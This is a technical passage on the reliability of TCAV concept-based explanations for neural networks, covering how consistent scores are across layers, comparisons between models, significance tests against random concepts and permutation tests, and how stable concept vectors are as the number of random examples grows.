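where $g$ repeats with period $v_1$, $M$ is a non-zero matrix and $b$ is a constant. A purely linear stretch of network qualifies, with $v_2 = Mv_1$. Otherwise the network would need a repeating pattern whose period happened to match the concept vector, which they consider unlikely.

Replacing negative activations with zero, a common operation, is enough to make concept vectors inconsistent across layers. Suppose adding a concept vector raises an activation by 2. If the activation starts at 3, the output rises from 3 to 5, a change of 2. If it starts at −1, the output rises from 0 to 1, a change of 1, so no single vector in the later layer matches both changes.

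This rules out exact equivalence, but it doesn't follow that TCAV scores must disagree. The definition concerns a full step and all activations, whereas a score depends only on the sign of one logit's slope. By the chain rule, the sensitivity in the earlier layer is

$$\nabla h_{l_2}(a_2) \cdot J(x)\,v_1$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones. A test in the earlier layer is therefore the same as a test in the later layer with a different vector for each picture. The scores will agree if those vectors mostly lie on the same side as $v_2$ for the purposes of the logit. Whether they do is an empirical question.

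Nicolson and colleagues first measured the gap between the two sides of their definition for "striped" in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The ordinary concept vectors matched better than vectors from random pictures, but worse than a later-layer vector that the researchers had optimised to match, and even that vector left an error. They suspect that each layer represents different components of a concept. When they generated images that strongly activated the "car" vectors, the images for early layers showed box-like shapes and those for later layers showed recognisable parts of cars.

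### How often layers disagree

Scores for the same concept and class sometimes contradict each other across layers. In a small network trained on Elements, a synthetic data set of coloured and textured shapes, Nicolson and colleagues scored the concept "cross" for the class "solid red squares". The score in one layer suggested that crosses raise the class output, and the score in the next suggested that they lower it. The classifiers for shape concepts were more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer tested, so accuracy gave no reason to discard either score. The first score is suspicious because a cross is no evidence of a square, but an analyst of a real network would seldom have such a clear rule.

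The problem was milder with natural images. In a late block of ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to support "tiger" and "leopard", but in earlier blocks both classes appeared insensitive to it. Accuracy was above 96 per cent in all of these blocks.

To find out how common this is, the researchers defined a layer consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class. It uses the null score, the mean TCAV score of random concepts in the same layer, as the dividing line:

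$$\left|\,2\left(\text{share of layers above the null score} - 0.5\right)\right|$$

The result is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. A value of 0.5 means that a quarter of the layers fall on the opposite side from the rest.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with an even split | 5.5% | 2.1% |
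| Pairs at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |

The means imply that, on average, roughly 8 and 7 per cent of layers fell on the minority side. If a coin toss decided the side of each of eight layers, the mean consistency would be only about 0.27, so the layers agree far more than they would by chance. But a serious disagreement rate of 14 to 23 per cent is high for anyone who tests a single layer and reports the result as a fact about the whole network.

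These figures may also overstate how consistent the scores are. The measure includes only scores that pass a significance test, so a pair with only one significant layer would be perfectly consistent by definition. It also ignores the size of the scores, so 0.55 and 0.95 count as full agreement when the null score is 0.5. The ImageNet figure covers 16 chosen concepts, six classes and the last eight blocks that the researchers considered suitable.

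### The last layers as a stand-in for earlier ones

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from a different measure. It proposes computing scores only in the penultimate layer, just before the logits, and using them for the last few layers as well. In any layer followed only by weighted sums, as this one is, each vector's score is 0 or 1, so a single dot product gives it. Nicolson and colleagues left such layers out of their main experiments for this reason.

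Aslam and colleagues define agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between a layer's TCAV score and the penultimate layer's, averaged over concepts. They tested four networks on five data sets, with 50 combinations of concept and class. With difference of means, agreement was mostly above 0.75 as far back as four layers before the penultimate one. The results for ResNet-50 show how much this depends on the data:

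| Block, from last to earliest | Faces (CelebA) | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Synthetic shapes (SCDB) | ImageNet | ImageNet, with SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 4.1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 4.0 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 3.5 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 3.4 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

The first row is weak evidence because ResNet-50 only averages activations over positions in the picture between block 4.2 and the penultimate layer. Averaging is linear, and linear operations are the one ordinary case in which consistent vectors exist. Difference of means finds these vectors automatically if the analyst uses the same pictures in both layers. Block 4.1 provides the first real test, and agreement there ranges from perfect on faces to poor on ImageNet.

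The ImageNet column covers only one concept, stripes, across several animal classes. An agreement of 0.244 means the scores differ by about 0.76 on average, so some of them must lie on opposite sides of 0.5. Distance from the output doesn't fully predict agreement. In DenseNet-121, another image classifier, agreement on faces was 0.200 in the layer just before the penultimate one and 0.999 one layer earlier.

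Part of the disagreement comes from how the analyst computes the vector. In RoBERTa, a language model, agreement was 1.000 in all five layers with difference of means, but between 0.44 and 0.70 with an SVM. On ImageNet, the SVM usually gave higher agreement, and Aslam and colleagues recommend it there. Choosing an estimator because it makes layers agree is risky, however, since two layers can give the same wrong answer.

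The same objection applies more strongly to *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which merges a concept's vectors from many layers into one. The method compresses the vectors to a common size, trains a second network to align those of the same concept, fuses them, and converts the result back into a vector for each layer. The paper reports much less variation in TCAV scores across layers. But training the fusion step directly penalizes that variation, with three times the weight given to preserving the original vectors, so the reduction doesn't independently show that the scores are more accurate. If layers represent different parts of a concept, the method may also remove real differences between them.

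Nicolson and colleagues advise computing vectors in several layers and looking at all the scores. A claim about the network is more credible if the scores agree, and if they don't, the claim should specify the layer. In a network the researchers trained to detect melanoma, a ruler in the photograph appeared to favour a malignant diagnosis in one block and count against it in another. The accuracies for the two blocks differed by less than one percentage point, and they drew no conclusion about the effect of rulers.

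Comparing the size of sensitivities across layers needs a further correction, because a step of length one may be large in one layer and tiny in another. In their consistency experiments, Nicolson and colleagues typically set the step to 1 per cent of the average length of the layer's activation vectors. Multiplying each sensitivity by that average length makes sensitivities from different layers more comparable.

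### Two models

Different networks have different activation spaces, so an analyst can't use one network's concept vector in another. The analyst can reuse the concept pictures, counterexamples, test pictures and estimator, but has to learn a new vector for each network and choose layers that seem to correspond.

The logits are not directly comparable either. Adding a multiple of $v \cdot a$ to all the logits of a softmax classifier, where $v$ is the concept vector and $a$ the layer's activations, leaves every probability unchanged. But if the multiple is large enough, every class gets a TCAV score of 1. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore have very different scores. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does little to prevent this. A logit contrast avoids the problem because the shared term cancels.

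The estimator can also create a false difference between models. *Navigating Neural Space* compares architectures by how far the TCAV score is from 0.5, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 count the same. On a task where the concepts were the only valid features, pattern vectors reached the maximum distance for two image models, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but vectors made from classifier weights did not fully reveal the models' dependence on the concepts.

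A fair test of comparisons between models needs two models whose reliance on a concept differs in a known way. Yang and Kim (2019) built such a test in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. (Been Kim also led the work that introduced TCAV.) They cut out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into scenes of ten kinds, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations had 1,000 pictures, so neither the object nor the scene gave any clue to the other. They then trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

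Removing one part of the picture at a time confirmed that the two models relied on different things:

| Test pictures | Object model's accuracy | Scene model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

A good explanation method should assign dogs much more importance in the object model than in the scene model. Yang and Kim measured this difference and called it the model contrast score. For TCAV, they learned a "dog" vector in each model from 100 pictures with dogs and 100 scenes without objects, and averaged the TCAV scores over the layers that passed a significance test. TCAV had the largest contrast of the methods they compared, just ahead of GradCAM, a saliency method that uses the last convolutional layer.

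This result favored TCAV in 2019, but the size of its lead means little. The saliency methods' scores were the average brightness of a region of the picture, which may change only slightly between models. TCAV's score is the fraction of examples with positive sensitivity, so it can jump from near 0 to near 1 when small sensitivities change sign. The two models also had no classes in common, so the test mixed a comparison of models with a comparison of classes.

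A second experiment avoided both problems. Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers on data in which dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, in two types of scene, and so on up to all ten. Every bamboo forest picture contained a dog, so a dog was a perfect clue to a bamboo forest for the first model but useless to the last. Yang and Kim then removed the dogs from the bamboo forest pictures, measured how much accuracy each model lost, and checked whether the explanation methods followed the same trend. TCAV's scores correlated most strongly with the loss of accuracy, again closely followed by GradCAM's. A correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so this result is more convincing.

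The evidence supports a rough ranking of models better than a precise one. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points in the six models with dogs in up to six types of scene, and by at most 2 points in the other four, so a method could achieve a high correlation just by telling these two groups apart. Nicolson and colleagues point out that real photographs make it hard to establish exactly how a concept relates to a class. If an analyst can remove the concept from the pictures, as Yang and Kim did, the loss of accuracy is a better basis for comparing models than the scores, because a percentage point means the same in every model.

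## How do random concepts show whether a score is more than chance?

Random pictures can produce any TCAV score, even 1, so a high score for stripes is evidence about stripes only if random pictures rarely produce one as high. Researchers use two significance tests to check this, and often cite the same paper for both.

### A test against 0.5

The test that Kim and colleagues describe involves no random concept. The analyst keeps the same concept pictures, draws a new batch of random counterexamples, learns a new vector and computes a new TCAV score. Kim and colleagues repeat this typically 500 times, on the reasoning that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the mean score differs from 0.5. With $R$ runs, a mean score $\bar T$ and a standard deviation $s$, the statistic is

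$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{R}}$$

The further $t$ lies from zero, the smaller the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true mean were 0.5. A concept passes if its p-value is below a threshold. Kim and colleagues set the threshold with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. They use $m = 2$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.025. They don't explain which two tests they mean.

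### A test against random concepts

The second test compares the concept's scores with those of random concepts. Nicolson and colleagues learn 30 vectors per concept, each from the same concept pictures and a different random set. They also learn random vectors, each from a pair of random sets, with one set in the role of the concept. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, then compares the two mean scores:

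$$t = \frac{\bar T_C - \bar T_{\text{rand}}}{\sqrt{s_C^2/R_C + s_{\text{rand}}^2/R_{\text{rand}}}}$$

A concept passes if p is below 0.01, and it supports the class if its mean score is above the null score, $\bar T_{\text{rand}}$.

The original TCAV paper tests scores against 0.5, but Nicolson and colleagues attribute the comparison with random concepts' scores to it, as do Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*. Even Been Kim, in later work with Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, calls a concept related to a class if its score differs significantly from the scores of random concepts. When a paper cites it, "the TCAV significance test" may therefore refer to either test.

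The choice makes little difference if random concepts average 0.5. They usually should, because swapping two random sets of the same size turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, and either order is equally likely. Nicolson and colleagues report that the null score is often very close to 0.5.

The symmetry fails if some pictures have a sensitivity of exactly zero, because the TCAV score counts them as negative. If 20 per cent of the class's pictures have a zero gradient, random concepts average 0.4. Suppose a real concept has a mean score of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.10 over 30 runs. Testing it against 0.5 gives a $t$ of −2.7, which is significant at 0.025 and suggests that the concept counts against the class. Comparing it with 30 random vectors that average 0.40, with the same standard deviation, gives a $t$ of +1.9, which is not significant and has the opposite sign.

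Captum's image tutorial effectively runs the first test, though it looks like the second, because the scores it compares mirror each other. It uses a p-value threshold of 0.05 and does not correct for testing three layers. As a control, the tutorial pairs one random set with three others and gets a much higher p-value. This offers little reassurance, because a test on three pairs would also miss most real differences. An analyst could run the second test by comparing the scores for "striped" with the scores from pairs of random sets, preferably using each set in only one pair.

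### Random concepts that match the real one

A random concept is a fair control only if it resembles the real one in everything except meaning. Posada-Moreno and colleagues make this point about ACE, a method that cuts patches out of pictures, groups them into candidate concepts and scores each group with TCAV. ACE pads each patch with a plain colour and enlarges it, but its random concepts consist of whole pictures, so the vector for a candidate concept may represent the padding and enlargement as well as the content of the patches. Comparing two sets of whole pictures can't reveal this effect, since neither set has padding.

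In SPACE, their alternative to ACE, Posada-Moreno and colleagues cut random patches from pictures of other classes and process them the same way as the concept patches. They tested both methods on networks that detect cracks in concrete. In the example runs, SPACE's crack concepts scored 1, while most of the ACE concepts that contained cracks scored close to 0 for the class "cracked". They attribute the low scores to ACE's segmentation, padding and resizing. SPACE changes several other steps too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random controls. Even so, if the concept pictures are cropped, tinted or drawn from another collection, the random concepts should be as well.

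### How the number of runs affects the result

Suppose that a concept has a mean score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. After 10 runs, the test against 0.5 gives

$$t = \frac{0.02}{0.10/\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.63$$

with a p-value of about 0.54. After 500 runs with the same mean and standard deviation, $t$ is about 4.5 and p is about 0.00001. The concept starts to pass at roughly 130 runs, even though nothing about the network, the pictures or the size of the effect has changed. The extra runs only measure the mean more precisely, and a mean of 0.52 still indicates that a small step toward the concept raises the logit for barely more than half of the pictures.

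Comparing with random concepts doesn't remove this problem. If the random vectors average 0.50 with the same standard deviation, Welch's test gives a $t$ of about 0.8 with 30 vectors in each group and 3.2 with 500, which is significant at the 0.01 level. A p-value is therefore hard to interpret without the mean score and the number of runs.

### Why a fixed set of random pictures can pass

A more serious problem with repeated runs is that both tests keep the concept pictures fixed and redraw only the counterexamples, so they can give a consistent result even if the "concept" is itself a random set.

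Kim and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it is easy to work out for difference-of-means vectors. Let the supposed concept consist of $n$ random pictures that stay fixed, and let each run draw $N$ fresh random pictures from the same source. In run $r$ the unscaled vector is

$$u_r = \bar a_P - \bar a_r$$

where $\bar a_P$ is the mean activation of the fixed pictures and $\bar a_r$ that of the fresh ones. If one activation has variance $\sigma^2$ across pictures, its average over $n$ pictures has variance $\sigma^2/n$. For that entry of the vector, then,

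$$\text{Var}(u_r) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Two runs $r$ and $s$ have only the fixed pictures in common, so their covariance is $\sigma^2/n$. The correlation between them is

$$\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n + \sigma^2/N} = \frac{N}{N+n}$$

When each run compares the same 50 random pictures with 50 fresh ones, the vectors from different runs have a correlation of 0.5. With 500 fresh pictures the correlation is 0.91, so larger batches of counterexamples make a meaningless vector more stable. This happens because the 50 fixed pictures differ a little from the average random picture, and every run picks up the same accidental difference. Consistency across runs is therefore poor evidence that a concept is meaningful.

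The effect on the tests is easiest to calculate in a layer followed only by weighted sums, where all pictures share one gradient $g$ and each vector scores 0 or 1. Run $r$ scores 1 if $g \cdot \bar a_P$ is larger than $g \cdot \bar a_r$. When the two sets have the same size, both numbers come from the same distribution. The share of runs that score 1 is therefore the percentile at which $g \cdot \bar a_P$ falls, and a random draw is equally likely to fall at any percentile.

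So in such a layer, a random concept's long-run mean score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only about one in ten random concepts will average between 0.45 and 0.55. With 500 runs, the test against 0.5 passes every concept whose mean score lies outside that range.

| Test | Runs | Threshold | Random sets that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean against 0.5 | 10 | 0.025 | 36% |
| Mean against 0.5 | 500 | 0.025 | 90% |
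| Welch's test against random concepts | 30 and 30 | 0.01 | 39% |

In the first row, a set passes if all ten scores agree. In the last row, the random vectors are assumed to score 1 exactly half the time. A sound test would pass 2.5 per cent of random sets in the first two rows and 1 per cent in the last. More runs make the problem worse because they measure each set's accidental difference more precisely.

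These rates apply to the extreme case where the remainder is linear. In earlier layers the gradient differs between pictures, so scores are less extreme and the rates may be lower. But the correlation of $N/(N+n)$ between vectors holds in every layer.

The t-test correctly detects that the average score for this particular set of pictures, compared with fresh random pictures, isn't 0.5, but that is true of nearly any set. To make a claim about stripes in general, an analyst has to allow for the choice of striped pictures, which redrawing the counterexamples doesn't do.

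The random vectors in the second test are not fully independent either. If an analyst builds them from all pairs of a few random sets, many pairs share a set. When the sets are of equal size, two vectors that use the same set as the concept have a correlation of 0.5, so 30 vectors built this way contain less information than 30 independent ones.

### The "dotted" result for zebras

Kim and colleagues support their test with the zebra comparison in GoogLeNet. The test eliminated the vectors that gave "dotted" a high score in mixed4a, a middle layer. Zebras have no dots, so the test seems to have removed a false result.

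However, the example is hard to reconcile with 500 runs. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of $m$ can't have a standard deviation above about $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, so with 500 runs, any concept with a mean score above about 0.55 passes the test against 0.5, however much its scores vary. If "dotted" failed, perhaps its mean was close to 0.5 and only some of the runs gave high scores. That would be a good reason to repeat the procedure, since an analyst who relied on one of those runs would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Alternatively, Kim and colleagues may have used fewer runs or a different comparison. They report neither the scores nor the p-values.

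It is also unclear what they redrew between runs for the zebra chart. They describe the test only for random counterexamples, but the chart shows relative TCAV, in which the counterexamples for "dotted" are other textures.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* reconstructs two of the original TCAV experiments on GoogLeNet and finds that every result passes the t-test, as we would expect from the calculation above. The paper also points out that nobody knows which concepts GoogLeNet really uses in these experiments. It might use zigzags to recognise zebras, and it might also use dots, which have sharp light-dark edges like stripes. The removal of "dotted" agrees with common sense, but it is a single case and there is no other standard to check it against.

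### Redrawing the concept set

The direct remedy is to draw both new concept pictures and new counterexamples in every run. If the runs share no pictures, the vectors of a random concept are independent, its scores average 0.5 in the long run, and a random set passes at about the rate set by the threshold. For a real concept such as stripes, the spread of the scores then includes the effect of which striped pictures were chosen.

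Redrawing the examples for each run is easy with a large labelled collection. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) do ten runs on handwritten digits and heartbeat recordings, each with a new draw of 200 concept examples, 200 counterexamples and a set of test examples. They measure how accurately a classifier detects each concept, but the same design would work for TCAV scores.

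An analyst can split a small concept set and score each part separately. The 120 striped pictures in Captum's tutorial would make four sets of 30. Four scores are too few for a precise test, but they would show if the result depended on a few unusual pictures.

Another option is the bootstrap, in which each run draws pictures from the concept set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The standard deviation of the scores across runs estimates the uncertainty in the score. Dividing it by $\sqrt{R}$, as the t-test does, would again make the estimated uncertainty shrink as runs are added, even though every run draws from the same 50 or 120 pictures.

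An analyst can also keep the concept set fixed and treat the random concepts in exactly the same way. Each random concept then has its own fixed set of pictures, goes through the same number of runs and ends up with one mean score. If $b$ of $K$ random concepts score at least as far from the null score as the real concept does, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{K+1}$$

With 99 random concepts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. In this design, an analyst can't make a weak result significant by adding runs, because extra runs also make the mean scores of the random concepts more precise. The main drawback is the added computation, since 99 random concepts with 30 runs each require 2,970 extra vectors per layer.

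None of these designs helps if the whole collection is biased. For example, if every striped picture in the collection shows fabric, every new sample of striped pictures drawn from it will show fabric too.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test builds its null distribution from the concept pictures and counterexamples. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* pools the two sets, shuffles their labels, learns a vector from the shuffled labels and computes its score. It repeats this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from the neutral value as the real vector's score. Both groups change with every shuffle, so this test avoids the problem of a fixed random set.

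To compare the tests, the paper looks for classes that should have nothing to do with the concepts. It chooses "apron" for colours and "great white shark" for textures, and counts every significant result as a false positive. For sharks, the shares at a threshold of 0.05 were:

| Test | New score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Randomly drawn directions | 40% | 80% |
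| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The new score is the paper's own finite-step measure, described earlier. The permutation test did best with both scores. The null in the middle row uses directions drawn at random, without any pictures. It probably did worse because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and vectors learned from pictures, even mislabelled ones, tend to follow the directions of greater variation. Randomly drawn directions don't, so they may make the range of chance scores look too narrow.

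The percentages are imprecise because they appear to come from only 15 tests, three textures in each of five layers, so each result changes a percentage by almost 7 points. The 13 per cent would then be two results, which doesn't differ clearly from the 5 per cent that a sound test would allow.

If the labels made no difference, a permutation test would pass no more than about 5 per cent of the time, so the 60 per cent needs a different explanation. The high rate suggests that the shark logit responds, perhaps very weakly, to the directions that separate these textures. The TCAV score counts signs, so a tiny but consistent response can give an extreme score. Some of the "false positives" may therefore be true, if unimportant. The paper acknowledges that it chose the two classes because they seemed unrelated to the concepts, and that the true sensitivity is unknown. It suggests using an untrained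 network instead, where the true sensitivity is known, but concept classifiers are often less accurate there, so a good result might not carry over to trained networks.

The permutation test fails in the opposite way to the t-test when the rest of the network is linear. Every vector then scores 0 or 1, so each shuffled vector is as far from 0.5 as the real one. The p-value is therefore always 1, and no concept can pass. According to the paper, scores become more extreme toward the output, so the test probably loses power gradually over the later layers. Replacing the count with the average sensitivity would avoid the ties, because two vectors that both score 1 can still differ in how much they raise the logit.

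Shuffling also leaves some of the concept in the null. When 50 striped pictures and 50 random ones are shuffled into two equal groups, one group typically gets 27 or 28 striped pictures and the other 22 or 23. This leaves about a tenth of the original difference between the sets. If stripes are very distinct in the layer, this difference can dominate the shuffled vector once it is scaled to length one. Some shuffled vectors then point toward "striped" or directly away from it and score as extremely as the real one, so the test may miss a genuine effect.

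A permutation test can also check the concept classifier's accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply one from earlier work to concept classifiers in three networks for images and heartbeats, including an Inception V3 network trained to recognise birds, where the concepts include wing colour. All the classifiers passed at the 0.05 level except some in two layers of the bird network, and those classifiers also did poorly on new pictures. Like accuracy, the test concerns the layer, not the class logit.

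Checking accuracy on held-out pictures is an easy way to detect a fixed random set, whose accuracy should be near one half however consistent its TCAV scores are. With 33 held-out pictures, though, a classifier performing at chance gets 22 or more right about 4 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 67 per cent is only weak evidence that the vector represents anything.

### Many concepts, classes and layers

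At a threshold of 0.05, 5 per cent of meaningless results pass even when the test is sound, and a TCAV study can easily include hundreds of tests. Kim and colleagues' GoogLeNet chart for "golf ball" covers three textures in ten layers, or 30 scores for one class. At their threshold of 0.025, 0.75 of these would pass by chance on average. A Bonferroni correction for all 30 would set the threshold at about 0.0017.

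Studies that run many tests need much stricter thresholds. Nicolson and colleagues tested 96 concept-class pairs in eight blocks of ResNet-50, for a total of 768 combinations. They lowered their threshold to 0.01 to reduce false discoveries, but about eight combinations would still pass by chance if no concept had any effect. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.05/768, or about 0.000065. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested 112 concepts on their bird network and reported significance at 0.05. If none of those concepts were present in a layer, five or six would be expected to pass there.

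Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent. That suits studies where people will act on any single finding, such as an audit for racial bias. For an exploratory search, it may be enough to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate with a less strict threshold, which depends on how many small p-values there are. Kim and colleagues say they aim to control the false discovery rate, but they use Bonferroni.

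Permutation tests need many shuffles when the significance threshold is strict. With the formula $(b+1)/(K+1)$, a p-value below 0.000065 requires more than 15,000. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* notes that the number of shuffles must grow in proportion to the number of layers, so the worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of layers. The paper therefore stops each test as soon as the result can't become significant. With 15 tests, for example, the corrected threshold is 0.0033. The test can stop once two shuffled vectors match the real one, because the p-value can't then fall below 2/500, or 0.004. The paper reports that its method is 250 times faster than TCAV in the best case and four times faster on average.

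The correction has to cover every test the analyst ran, including unreported ones. An analyst who tries five sets of striped pictures at each of four layers, then reports the best combination, has run 20 tests. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* recommends choosing the concept set whose shuffled scores vary least, to miss fewer real effects. This is safer than choosing the set with the highest score, but a narrow spread can be partly luck, so the final test should use a new set of shuffles.

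Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix a test that compares the score with the wrong null. The t-test passed every result on the apron and shark controls, both before and after a Bonferroni correction. The mean score of 0.52 after 500 runs has a p-value of about 0.00001, so it would also pass a correction for all 768 combinations.

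## How many random examples and repeated runs are enough?

Redrawing the random counterexamples may change a TCAV score from 0.7 to 0.5, even with the same network and concept pictures. Using more random examples per vector or averaging over more runs can reduce this variation. When the number of random pictures is limited, doing more of one means doing less of the other, since 2,000 pictures can be used to learn one vector from all of them or ten vectors from 200 each. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs when the goal is a stable score, while Schnoor and colleagues recommend a single vector and a smoother way of counting.

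### How fast the vector settles

Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept set fixed and let the number $N$ of random counterexamples grow. This matches common practice, where labelled concept pictures are scarce and random pictures are very easy to get. They measure variability as the sum of the variances of the concept vector's entries across repeated draws of the counterexamples.

For difference of means, the result is exact. The concept mean is the same in every draw, so all the variation comes from the mean of the $N$ random examples:

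$$\text{Var}(u) = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_R)}{N}$$

Here $\text{tr}(\Sigma_R)$ is the sum of the variances of the individual activations across random pictures. Doubling $N$ halves the variance, but halving the typical error takes four times as many pictures. An analyst can use the formula to choose $N$ after a small pilot sample. For example, if the summed variance is four times the squared length of the vector, 100 random pictures give a typical error of 20 per cent of the vector's length, and 400 give 10 per cent.

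For logistic regression, the $1/N$ rate holds only in the limit of large $N$, and the proof needs four assumptions. Random examples must lie on all sides of the concept mean. The classifier's offset must adjust at a steady rate as random examples outnumber concept examples. The vector must converge to a fixed limit. Very large activations must be rare, which is always true of bounded activations. Because the proof assumes that the vector converges, the theorem establishes only the rate of convergence.

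The first assumption is hard to verify, since it has to hold in every direction of a space with perhaps 100,000 dimensions. Wenkmann and Garreau illustrate it for a small network by projecting its activations onto two dimensions, but the assumption could still fail in other directions. They also provide numerical checks with their code.

The proof also shows where the logistic vector ends up. Let $\bar x$ be the mean activation of the $n$ concept pictures, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $Z$ the activations of a random picture. Rearranging the equations in the appendix gives the limit

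$$\beta_\infty = \frac{n}{\lambda}\left(\bar x - \frac{E[Z\,e^{\beta_\infty \cdot Z}]}{E[e^{\beta_\infty \cdot Z}]}\right)$$

This is again a difference of means, except that random pictures count more the further they lie in the concept's direction. For a given number of concept pictures, only their mean matters in the limit, not how much they vary around it. This may partly explain why different estimators gave such similar vectors in these experiments.

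### What the experiments measured

Wenkmann and Garreau varied $N$ from 10 to 300. At each value they learned 50 vectors, each from a new sample of random examples, and measured how much the vectors varied. They repeated this ten times. The pools of random examples ranged from 1,000 for images to 50,000 for text.

The experiments covered four types of data. For images, the main network was ResNet-50, with striped, zigzagged and dotted textures as concepts. For tables, a small network used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the concepts were "male" and "female". The text experiments used film reviews and sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For combined image and text data, the models were CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. With CLIP, the similarity between a zebra picture and the phrase "a photo of a zebra" replaced the class logit.

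Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that vector variance falls roughly as 1/*N* in all these settings. Their appendix allows a closer check, because it fits a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to many of the results. If the variance fell exactly as 1/*N*, $b$ would be zero and going from 10 to 300 random examples would divide the variance by 30. For two middle layers of ResNet-50, the fitted curves imply these reductions:

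| Estimator | Layer | Vector variance divided by | Score variance divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2 | 21 | 10 |
| Difference of means | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Linear SVM | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Linear SVM | 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Difference of means comes close to the predicted rate. The SVM vectors, which are Captum's default, hardly stabilise. Wenkmann and Garreau note that some settings converge more slowly, as expected from results about a limit. Even if so, an analyst with 300 random pictures and an SVM doesn't get the benefit the theorem predicts.

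At $N = 300$, the fitted variances for layer 2 are still about 0.50 for the SVM and 0.03 for difference of means. For unit-length vectors, the variance equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between two independently learned vectors. So if the vectors were scaled to unit length, as the definition of TCAV requires, two SVM vectors for the same concept pictures would have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, compared with 0.97 for difference of means.

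### Why the score can stay unstable

An input's conceptual sensitivity is the dot product of the vector with a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as 1/*N* when the vector's does. The TCAV score, however, uses only the sign of the sensitivity. Let $\mu$ be the sensitivity that the input would have with unlimited random examples, and let $\sigma/\sqrt N$ be the standard deviation of its sensitivity when the vector comes from $N$ examples. If the errors are normal, the sign comes out wrong with probability

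$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt N\,|\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Ratio $\mu/\sigma$ | $N$ = 10 | $N$ = 100 | $N$ = 1,000 | $N$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 16% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row has no correct sign, so its percentage is the chance of each sign. A more precise vector brings the sensitivity closer to zero, but the sensitivity is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs with sensitivity at or near zero "borderline points" and argue that they keep the variance of the score from vanishing.

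The variance stays constant indefinitely only if some inputs have a $\mu$ of exactly zero and a non-zero gradient. (An input with a zero gradient never changes sign.) If $\mu$ is merely close to zero, as in the middle row, the variance eventually falls, but this may take far more examples than anyone would use, so the two cases can look the same in practice.

Testing more pictures of the class helps less than one might expect, because they all share the same concept vector. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra pictures are borderline, so that each one's directional derivative is equally likely to be positive or negative when the vector is retrained. If their signs changed independently, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If they all had the same gradient, their signs would change together, moving the score by 0.2 and giving it a standard deviation of 0.1. Real networks should usually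 fall between the two.

Wenkmann and Garreau report that the variance of the score stays approximately constant in most settings, but the fitted curves are less consistent. For difference of means in one layer of the film review classifier, the curve falls almost exactly as $1/N$. With an SVM on the census data, the score for "female" in the first layer still has a standard deviation of about 0.27 at $N = 300$, so a single run gives very little information. Borderline inputs can't fully explain the SVM results, because the SVM vectors themselves remained unstable.

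### What averaging over runs achieves

Multi-run TCAV averages the scores of several vectors, each learned with different random counterexamples. If $R$ runs are independent and each score has variance $v$, their average has variance $v/R$. To test this, Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random pictures into different numbers of subsets, learned one vector from each subset and averaged the scores. The variance of the average was roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs.

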